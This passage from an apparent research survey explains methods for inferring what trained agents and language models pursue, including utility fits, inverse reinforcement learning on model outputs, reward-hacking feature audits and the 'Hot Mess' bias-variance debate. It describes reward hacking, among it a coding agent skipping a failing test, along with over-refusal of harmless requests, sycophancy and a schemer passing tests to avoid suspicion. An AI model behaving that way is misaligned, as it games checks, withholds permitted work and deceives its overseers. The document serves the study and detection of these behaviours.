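2. Represent the agent by ten hidden numbers, w, and give each object the value v = φ·Sw. The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others.
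3. Convert values into choice probabilities with an exponential formula like the one above, treating "reaches neither object" as a third option with a value of 0.
4. Simulate a training stage by adjusting w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases J = p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal, h(p) is its entropy, which is greatest when p is one half, and τ is the weight on entropy. A second stage starts from the w that the first stage left.
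5. Compare the predictions with the agents' observed choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. These amount to 57 numbers, which all the agents share.

The entropy term keeps p from climbing all the way to 1. If the goal is the only object in the maze, a completed stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. By then, it has changed the hidden numbers by

change in w = (1/τ − v) × Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

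where v is the goal's value at the start of the stage. A goal that already has some value therefore causes less learning. To see the effect, let 1/τ be 1.4, start every feature at 0, and assume that all features learn equally fast with no spillover:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
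| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.7 because it is red. The second stage can add only the remaining 0.7, which red and cross share equally, and it doesn't reduce the value of diamonds. This arithmetic reproduces the findings that early goals persist, shared features strengthen and training order matters.

In the fitted model, some features were learned faster than others, with relative strengths of 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. These strengths match the two agents described earlier, since cross outweighs red but red outweighs diamond.

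Brown and Young measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies match. On training histories left out of the fit, the average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming that all three results were equally likely. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092, so the training history explained much of the behaviour but not all of it. On the data used for fitting, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% excluding episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assuming equal chances.

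Knowing the earlier goal helped much more than knowing the order. A version without the order had an error of 0.155 on held-out histories, almost as low as the full method's, while one that used only the last goal had an error of 0.207. All the agents shared one network design and one training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and it is unclear what the equivalent features would be for a language model.

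### Five hundred outcomes for a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied the held-out test to 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated most prompts ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the two outcomes. These were stated preferences, since nothing happened as a result of an answer.

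They fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a variance σ² as well as an average utility μ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula behaves much like the Boltzmann one, except that its variances allow answers to be less consistent for some outcomes than for others.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, which also answered more decisively. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that some of the values were alarming. For example, they fitted a curve of utility against the number of lives saved in each country, then calculated which numbers had equal utility. By this measure, OpenAI's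 GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The range of outcomes probably accounts for some of this coherence. The list includes an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of $500,000, and any system that can tell good news from bad will rank them consistently. But narrower lists have given similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven newer models on separate lists of religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The first three lists mention numbers of lives saved, which may make many comparisons easy, but accuracy was still 92.1% on the policy list, which has no such numbers.

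### Order, wording and the missing neutral answer

Critics of these experiments have focused on how the questions are asked, including the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it chose whichever was option "A". It chose the money in either position when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference when the prompt allows no neutral answer, and they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better. However, a bias towards "A" that outweighs a weak preference would produce the same pattern, and averaging would cancel that bias too. On either interpretation, only the weak preferences are in doubt. The problem persists in newer models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, included a term for position in their fit and found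 large biases in several of the 20 models they tested.

Evidence is mixed on whether changing the wording or format of questions changes a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and relabelled the options, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across versions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stability in five models, including GPT-4o. Listing the answers to opinion-survey questions in reverse, or asking models to reply with only an answer's number, often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking models to give reasons first significantly changed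 their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

These findings are compatible because utilities for 500 very different outcomes can stay highly correlated even if many close comparisons flip. A conclusion based on a small gap between two scores needs a more careful check of the wording than one based on a large gap.

The forced choice itself may matter most. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries used in the exchange-rate analysis. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. This is not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, but it is a reason to doubt the ten-to-one figure. The model may still have a leaning, since it may have learned to answer "No preference" to any question that ranks nationalities.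 A forced answer is evidence about what a model does when it has to pick, and is a poor guide to settings where it can decline.

### From choices to actions

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles language models endorse in general (their stated preferences) with the decisions they make in concrete scenarios (their revealed preferences).

How closely a model's stated ranking of values matches the ranking implied by its choices depends heavily on the answers allowed. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against one another. They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both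 parts forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract part, because this removed comparisons on which it had no firm preference. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave them so often that the correlation dropped to around zero or below.

The dilemmas were still hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* were too. In their experiments, a model chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it chose. More capable models again had fewer circular triples and stronger preferences. However, concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

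Some of these preferences had a clear direction. When outputs were of similar length, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 Elo points lower, which means they would lose to otherwise similar questions about 86% of the time. Avoiding them was not a deviation, because the experimenter offered a choice, but evading an assigned question for the same reason would be.

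The finding that almost every model preferred "leisure" questions is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues had language models write these questions by working backwards from what models write when free to write anything, whereas people wrote the other questions. Since the models also preferred well-written prompts, some of the effect could come from style.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would do better work for an outcome it preferred. They told the model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three language-model judges compared pairs of entries, one written for each kind of outcome, without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts covering essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, the entry written for the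 preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Even offering to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with no stated stakes.

The models could write better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to the sponsor. When the competition would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. This is fairly strong evidence that these rankings do not work as incentives, at least for the models and tasks tested. Developers would want an assistant to behave this way, because the quality of an essay should not depend on which charity benefits. Preferences might still affect decisions that leave more to the model's discretion. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice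 and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Rankings and goals

A good score on the held-out test shows that a compact description of the system's choices also covers choices nobody used to construct it. This is strong evidence against noise, but most other explanations for a deviation also predict orderly choices. A system that always picked the option with the longer description would produce a perfect ranking with no circular triples, though it would be odd to call length its goal. A reward-seeking model could be equally coherent if it always gave the answer it expected a grader to like, and so could a model with a consistent false belief about one of the options.

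Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict utilities from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted to the choices. The activations therefore contain information about the ranking, but the model may not use that information when it chooses. For example, an internal measure of how pleasant a text sounds would correlate with many of the 500 utilities. To show that a model relies on this information, researchers would have to alter those activations and check that its choices change accordingly.

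Choice experiments with language models also provide little evidence about whether a system would find new means to an outcome, because the experimenter supplies both options and the model only has to name one. Brown and Young's agents did have to find a route through an unfamiliar maze, but they used the same four moves they had practised in training. If a coding agent prefers "the change is deployed" to "the tests are left alone" in 99% of questions, there is good reason to suspect that deployment is its target. But investigators would have to make the test files read-only and watch the agent work to find out whether it would look for another route.

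## Reconstructing a reward function from a language model's outputs

Choice experiments show how a language model chooses among options written by others. Researchers can also let the model answer in its own words, compare its answers with those it gave before some stage of training, and look for a reward function that would explain the difference. This applies inverse reinforcement learning to text, with the earlier model as the baseline and the later model treated as the expert whose behaviour the reward must explain. Most of this research treats the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as one action, so there are no later steps to discount.

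### Early work on toxic language

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to recover a trained language model's reward from its outputs. They trained two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, to write less toxic text using reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin, with a double penalty for ranking a pair in the wrong order.

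In a small demonstration, the 70M model completed sentences of the form "The [entity] is" with an adjective. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of its 500 completions came from a list of toxic adjectives, and afterwards none did. The reward recovered from this shift separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, though its ranking agreed only moderately with the true ranking.

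In the main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues fitted the reward to online comments already labelled toxic or non-toxic, instead of the models' own answers before and after training. Accuracy was 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This shows that a simple reward can separate toxic comments from harmless ones, but it is much weaker evidence about what either model had learned to favour.

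The experiments also showed how ambiguous rewards can be. Of the 60 versions of the smaller model's reward saved during fitting, eight classified comments about equally well but assigned very different reward values. Some gave large rewards to clean text, and others gave large penalties to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits a new task, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know what an existing model is pursuing.

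### A change in probabilities, written as a reward

Later methods start from the way developers usually set up this training. The model should earn a high reward without moving too far from the baseline, so training maximises

expected reward − β × (KL divergence of the trained policy from the baseline)

The parameter β sets the price of moving away. It works in the opposite direction from the β in the Boltzmann choice model, since a larger value here makes the reward matter less. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy that maximises this quantity is

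π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the baseline policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training takes the baseline's probabilities and reweights them, by more for answers with higher rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the two policies:

R(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

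The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Apart from that constant, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before training.

Suppose the coding agent with the failing test either marks it "skip" or reports the failure, and β is 1.

| Response | Baseline probability | Probability after training | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
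|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Reports the failure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.47 |

The reward for skipping is higher by ln(2.5 / 0.625) = ln 4, or about 1.39. An analyst who saw only the trained agent and applied the Boltzmann model would assign the two responses equal rewards, because the agent now chooses them equally often. The log-ratio gives a different result because it measures how much training changed the probability of each response.

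The method therefore also misses anything the baseline already did. If the agent had already skipped the test half the time before training, both ratios would be 1 and skipping would appear to carry no extra reward. Brown and Young's maze agents kept goals from early training through a later stage, and comparing the agents only before and after the later stage could easily miss such a goal. An outside investigator may also lack access to a suitable baseline.

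*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the baseline in the same formula as a prior and the reward as evidence. The agent's odds of skipping start at 1 to 4, the reward multiplies them by 4, and they end at 1 to 1. As in the Boltzmann model, the investigator can't determine the scale of the reward without knowing β. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.139 would have produced the same change.

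### Picking out the trained model's answer

Calculating these ratios directly requires the probability that each model assigns to a complete answer. Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning needs only samples of what the models write. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a separate neural network to estimate the reward as follows:

1. Give both models the same prompt, and collect one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline.
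2. Have the reward network score all five answers.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities. The probability that answer i came from the trained model is exp(Rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all five answers.
4. Adjust the network to make the correct answer more probable, and repeat over many prompts.

The coding agent example shows why this guessing game recovers the log-ratio. For simplicity, suppose the set contains one answer from each model, one a skip and the other a report. The probability that the trained agent skips and the baseline reports is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The skip therefore came from the trained agent in 80% of such sets, so the network does best by assigning it a probability of 80%. The formula in step 3 produces 80% exactly when the two scores differ by ln 4.

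The unknown Z(x) and the baseline's probabilities cancel in this calculation, so the method needs little enough compute to use on language models. Beigi and colleagues prove that if the formula holds, perfect performance at the task determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Potential shaping reduces to adding such a constant when an answer is a single action. The scores can therefore rank answers to one prompt but can't be compared across prompts. In practice, the network also has to extrapolate to answers that neither model produced often enough to appear in its data.

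Beigi and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the training reward. They used five existing reward models, with Llama-2-7B as the baseline, and compared each reconstructed reward with the one used in training. The paper's introduction reports a correlation of 0.89 or higher in every case, but the detailed results are a little lower, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 and an average of 0.865. The reconstructed and true rewards ranked two answers in the same order 84% to 88% of the time. The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 with 50,000.

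They then retrained the baseline with the reconstructed reward in place of the original. GPT-4 compared the new models' answers with those of the original trained models and preferred the new ones between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The reconstruction had therefore captured most of what was needed to reproduce the behaviour. But the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which copies the change in behaviour without building a separate reward, did slightly better on the same test, at 49.6% against 48.1%. Since the behaviour can be reproduced without finding an explicit reward, reproducing it with a reconstructed reward cannot show that the model pursues that reward.

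### Breaking the reward into features

A single number gives an investigator little idea of what a model favours. The next stage of *IR³* breaks it into parts. Just before the reward network produces its score, it holds a long list of activations, and the score is a weighted sum of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild such a list from a large dictionary of features, using only a few for any one answer. Because the score is a weighted sum, each feature in the rebuilt list adds or subtracts a definite amount:

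reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the answer, and ωᵢ is the reward per unit of that feature. For example, an answer with a reward of 3 might get 1 from a feature for relevant detail and 2 from a feature for repeating the same point. This dictionary describes the reward network. Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders to the language model itself, which gives a different kind of evidence.

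To find the features behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues start with answers they already know to be hacked. For each feature, they compare its average contribution on these answers with its contribution elsewhere:

(average on hacked answers − average overall) / standard deviation overall

If a feature contributes 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and contributes 0.5 on hacked answers, its score is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 3. A feature is flagged if it adds to the reward of hacked answers and scores above 2. Subtracting the overall average matters because a feature such as helpfulness may contribute a lot to the reward of all answers, hacked or not.

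The method flagged 22 features for a model that had learned to write overlong responses. GPT-4o labelled them from the passages that activated them most, and the labels fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, 19 features fell into groups such as stock refusals and hedging. When the researchers retrained this model with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the features represented something more specific than a general tendency to refuse.

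The abstract reports that the method identifies hacking features with more than 90% precision. The detailed results instead give the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen clean one. This was between 0.86 and 0.91 for the three kinds of hacking tested, which were excessive length, excessive refusal and a synthetic case where the researchers had built a flawed reward. For excessive length, using length alone as the score gave 0.79, so the features added something, but less than a comparison with random guessing, which gives 0.5, would suggest.

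These results depend on knowing what to look for. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against hacking nobody has anticipated. The passages used to label the features also came from the hacked examples. If those examples answer unusual prompts, a feature that responds only to a prompt's topic could look like a cause of hacking, because the reward's constant can differ between prompts. An investigator with one strange deviation and no theory of it could still read the feature scorecard, but it would not show which entries were suspicious.

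### A range of rewards in place of one

One response to ambiguity is to estimate how much of it remains. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers φ taken from a language model, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ. They start with a broad probability distribution over the weights θ and update it on pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the baseline. The probability of each pair follows a version of the Boltzmann formula:

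P(trained answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ of trained answer − φ of baseline answer)))

The parameter α is fixed in advance, and the method produces a distribution over possible rewards that is wide where the data leave the weights uncertain. The researchers split the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each as the starting point for the next. If the distribution widened in any round, they would take that as a warning that the evidence conflicted or that the assumed form of the reward was wrong.

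Their main tests again used models trained to avoid toxic text. For Llama-3.2-1B, they measured the spread of the distribution by the log-determinant of its covariance. In their approximation, this is the sum of the logarithms of all the weights' variances. The log-determinant was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after the sequence of updates, although accuracy was similar. Because the sum covers so many weights, a modest narrowing in each can change it greatly.

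A narrower distribution means less ambiguity only among rewards of the assumed form. If the model's outputs depend on something that no weighted sum of φ can express, more data will narrow the distribution around the wrong reward. The approximation also treats the weights as independent, which tends to understate uncertainty.

The uncertainty estimates were still useful for identifying answers whose reward should be distrusted. Uncertainty about an answer's reward correlated at 0.989 with the answer's distance from the training data. Part of this correlation is built into the method, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its inputs move away from their average. Investigators can still use the uncertainty to flag unfamiliar cases.

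The most informative test was training new models on the reconstructed rewards. The model trained on the first-round reward learned to game it, avoiding toxic words by losing the topic, repeating itself and breaking off in fragments. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original training reward and kept the text coherent. The first reward had fitted the available pairs reasonably well, but it failed on the kinds of text that training against it produced, which those pairs had never covered. Optimising a reward therefore tests it more strictly than checking whether it ranks familiar answers correctly.

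The method was less accurate when the target was harder to define. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, the reconstructed reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly for Llama-3.2-1B and 72.9% for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Because it misranked more than a quarter of the pairs, a reward for something as broad as helpfulness would be an unreliable basis for explaining any single deviation.

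### Learning from the direction of errors

Some pairs of answers narrow down the reward far more than others. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the pairs that a partly fitted reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, because each one shows which way the reward's weights should move. The paper calls these pairs failures, meaning failures of the reconstructed reward, not necessarily of the language model.

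Suppose a reward depends on how many insults and swear words an answer contains. In one pair of answers, the trained model's has one fewer of each than the baseline's. A penalty on insults, on swearing, or on both would explain this. In a second pair, the trained model's answer has one fewer insult but one more swear word. A penalty on swearing alone would wrongly favour the baseline's answer, and equal penalties on both would give a tie, so the second pair suggests a heavier penalty on insults. More pairs like the first could not have shown this, because both counts fall together in them.

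In the full method, one part of the reward learns from all pairs, and a second part learns only from failures, where it must achieve a larger margin or a more decisive preference. The method corrects obvious errors early in training and less obvious ones later. Patel and colleagues prove that the added requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. Almost any extra requirement would shrink the set, even a mistaken one, so the proof does not guarantee that the remaining rewards are closer to the truth.

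They tested the method on small models, of 135 million to 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic text. When they trained a new model on the reconstructed reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the original reward. The table shows a more troubling result for Pythia-410M. F1 measures how well the reward classifies answers, and 1 is the best score. Distance compares the reconstructed scores with the true ones after adjusting for their average and scale, and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the exact opposite.

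| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, margin-based | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary, maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, margin-based, with toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, margin-based, without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

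The method moved closer to the true reward when it had labels identifying the failures. Without labels, it classified answers better than any other version but ended up further from the true reward than the ordinary methods did. The paper's text reports the lowest error for the version without labels, which contradicts these figures. An investigator looking for an unknown target would have no labels and would see only the improvement in classification.

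### Weights on values named in advance

Researchers can also reduce ambiguity by deciding beforehand which values might matter. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech from research on people. In one scenario, someone asks for the speaker's opinion of a cake. The speaker privately rates the cake between one and five stars and chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not terrible". The politeness model assumes that the speaker weighs conveying the true rating, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues used a language model's choices to estimate the weight on each.

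The fitted weights predicted choices in held-out data with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. They also changed sensibly with the instructions. Telling models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative raised the weight on conveying the truth. Telling them to make someone feel good raised the weight on appearing kind and lowered the weight on being informative, a pattern the researchers had proposed as a signature of sycophancy.

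Weights like these are easy to interpret, and could show that a chatbot's flattery reflects a general trade-off. But the method would force a model with a fourth aim into the three categories provided. The researchers warn that other goals may describe language models better, and that such cognitive models rarely transfer beyond the kind of task they were built for.

### Why a good fit is not enough

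All of these methods assume that some reward explains the trained model's behaviour. In the log-ratio form, such a reward always exists. If two policies give some probability to the same answers, the reward can be defined as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the second policy's probabilities to the first's. The second policy is then exactly optimal for that reward, given the penalty for departing from the first. This holds even if the second policy came from small random changes to the first model's weights.

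The coding agent's reward of 1.39 for skipping therefore restates that its odds of skipping rose fourfold. The reconstructed reward would be the same whether a habit, a misreading or a general drive to get passing results caused that change in the two probabilities. Reconstructing a reward network or a list of feature weights is a stronger claim, because one rule has to cover many answers, but that rule may still describe a collection of separate habits.

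A high correlation with the training reward shows only that the method has recovered what training encouraged, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue. For example, a reward reconstructed from CoinRun's training levels could have matched the true reward almost perfectly, yet the agent ran past the coin once the coin was moved.

A behaviour can also have a high log-ratio reward even if the model never does it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They used the log-ratio as the model's score for each proposed route. On new networks, the score ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route. This can happen because the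 score depends on relative change. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to four in a billion while leaving a common alternative unchanged, the answer gains the same 1.39 as the skipped test. An investigator therefore needs to check how often the model produces high-reward outcomes.

Predicting behavior in new situations is better evidence. The investigator fits the reward on one set of prompts, freezes it, and uses it to predict how the trained model will differ from the baseline on prompts of another kind. The simplest test is rewording. Razin and colleagues found that log-ratio scores relied heavily on particular words and were usually less accurate than a separate scoring layer on paraphrased or translated answers. Raising the score of one answer could lower the score of another with the same meaning. On mathematics and code, however, the log-ratio scores did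 as well as the scoring layer or better, so the result of one kind of test does not predict the result of another.

The new situations should also be ones where rival rewards predict different behaviour. For the coding agent, one reward might favour skip marks and another a passing suite by any means. Both fit the original data equally well if skipping was the only way the agent got a false pass. With the test files read-only, only the second reward predicts that the agent will look for another way to pass. The reward should also predict the agent's behaviour better than a simple baseline, a copy trained to imitate the agent's old answers. If the agent then used a new method much more often than the baseline did, that would be evidence that it was pursuing a target. The reconstruction studies have worked mainly with single answers, which in *The Alignment Auditor* were only about 20 tokens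 long, and have not tested whether a reward recovered from such text predicts what an agent does over a long task.

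## Consistency, scatter and clusters across many deviations

Reconstructing a reward assumes that a system's outputs have something in common. Investigators can check this assumption more directly by comparing many deviations. They can run a model repeatedly on one task to see whether its errors are consistent, vary the situation to see what makes deviations more common, or sort a large collection of transcripts into groups.

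### Bias and variance in a model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error stays the same from run to run. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same question. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance:

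error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals cover all the questions in a set. The ratio is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For example, suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), and any wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from it. A model that is right 10% of the time therefore has an average squared error of 0.9 × 2 = 1.80, whichever wrong options it picks.

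If it always picks B when it is wrong, its average answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). Bias² is then 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which leaves 0.18 for variance. If it spreads its errors evenly, its average answer is (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), bias² falls to 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08, and variance rises to 0.72.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always B | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
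| 10% | Spread evenly over B, C and D | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| 60% | Always B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The first two rows show what the measure is for. In the third, the model's errors agree perfectly, yet it scores higher than the model that scatters its errors, because its correct answers also count as departures from its average. When all of a model's errors are the same wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. A model that does what its developers intended in 99% of runs and pursues the same unwanted outcome in the rest therefore scores 0.99. To find out whether rare deviations point in a consistent direction, an investigator has to set the correct runs aside and compare the deviations with one another.

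### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested models current in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice results, they mainly used a KL-divergence version of the split, and squared error gave the same overall pattern.

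Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions an agent took, in every setting measured. Models reason longer on harder questions, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at that question's median length. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. This is good evidence that long reasoning and scattered errors go together, but weaker evidence that the length causes the scatter, since some questions may have more wrong answers that look plausible after a long argument than after a short one.

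Model size had a less regular effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on those hard questions, and by the arithmetic above, higher accuracy raises the ratio even if the distribution of wrong answers doesn't change. The fall on easy questions is more convincing because it happened despite rising accuracy.

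The software results need similar caution, because a failed test does not show how the code went wrong. Hägele and colleagues recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed and compared this with passing them all. If the code passes a test 70% of the time, bias² is 0.3² = 0.09, variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and error-incoherence is 0.21 / (0.09 + 0.21) = 0.70, which equals the pass rate. High error-incoherence on SWE-bench therefore means that the agent often failed tests it could sometimes pass, whether or not the failures had a common cause.

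In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several answers to the same question divided the variance by the number of answers and did not change the bias. Averaging ten answers would cut the variance in the table's second row from 0.72 to 0.072. Such averaging is rarely possible for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

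Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, and that this makes reward hacking and badly specified training goals relatively more important. Their tasks involved little of either, because the training objective nearly matched the intended one. They expect that where the two objectives differ, the difference will come to account for most of the error as models improve. Their results therefore give little reason to expect that reward-seeking will look scattered.

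### The dispute over the measure

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an essay, objects that a ratio doesn't measure absolute risk. It imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but it could still pursue a goal against its users' interests. Conversely, a broken model that always gives the same answer has perfectly coherent errors.

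Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the imagined model would still be preferable, because any goal it pursued that it was not trained for would differ between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for goals that training had directly rewarded. His reply holds if the variance comes from many unrelated errors. But a model that pursued a single unwanted outcome in one run in a thousand would have an error-incoherence of 0.999, and all its deviations would have the same target.

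The essay also argues that the paper excludes deceptive schemers by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers do not want, which counts as bias. That is true once the schemer acts, but one that answered every test question correctly to avoid suspicion would contribute no error of either kind, so the measurements could not detect it.

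The smallest networks in the optimiser experiment had high bias because they could not follow the procedure, and the essay also objects that this has nothing to do with wanting the wrong thing. Sohl-Dickstein did not accept that this undermines the result. He argued that measured trends in small systems are a better guide to very capable ones than thought experiments are. But the objection is about what the bias in this experiment represents, and a longer trend would not settle that, even though trends may well extrapolate.

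The measure also combines failures that have different causes. An agent may produce scattered errors because it loses track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fails to look up a fact it needs, or considers everything relevant and still chooses badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help with the first problem but probably not the others, so a single variance figure is a poor guide to choosing a remedy.

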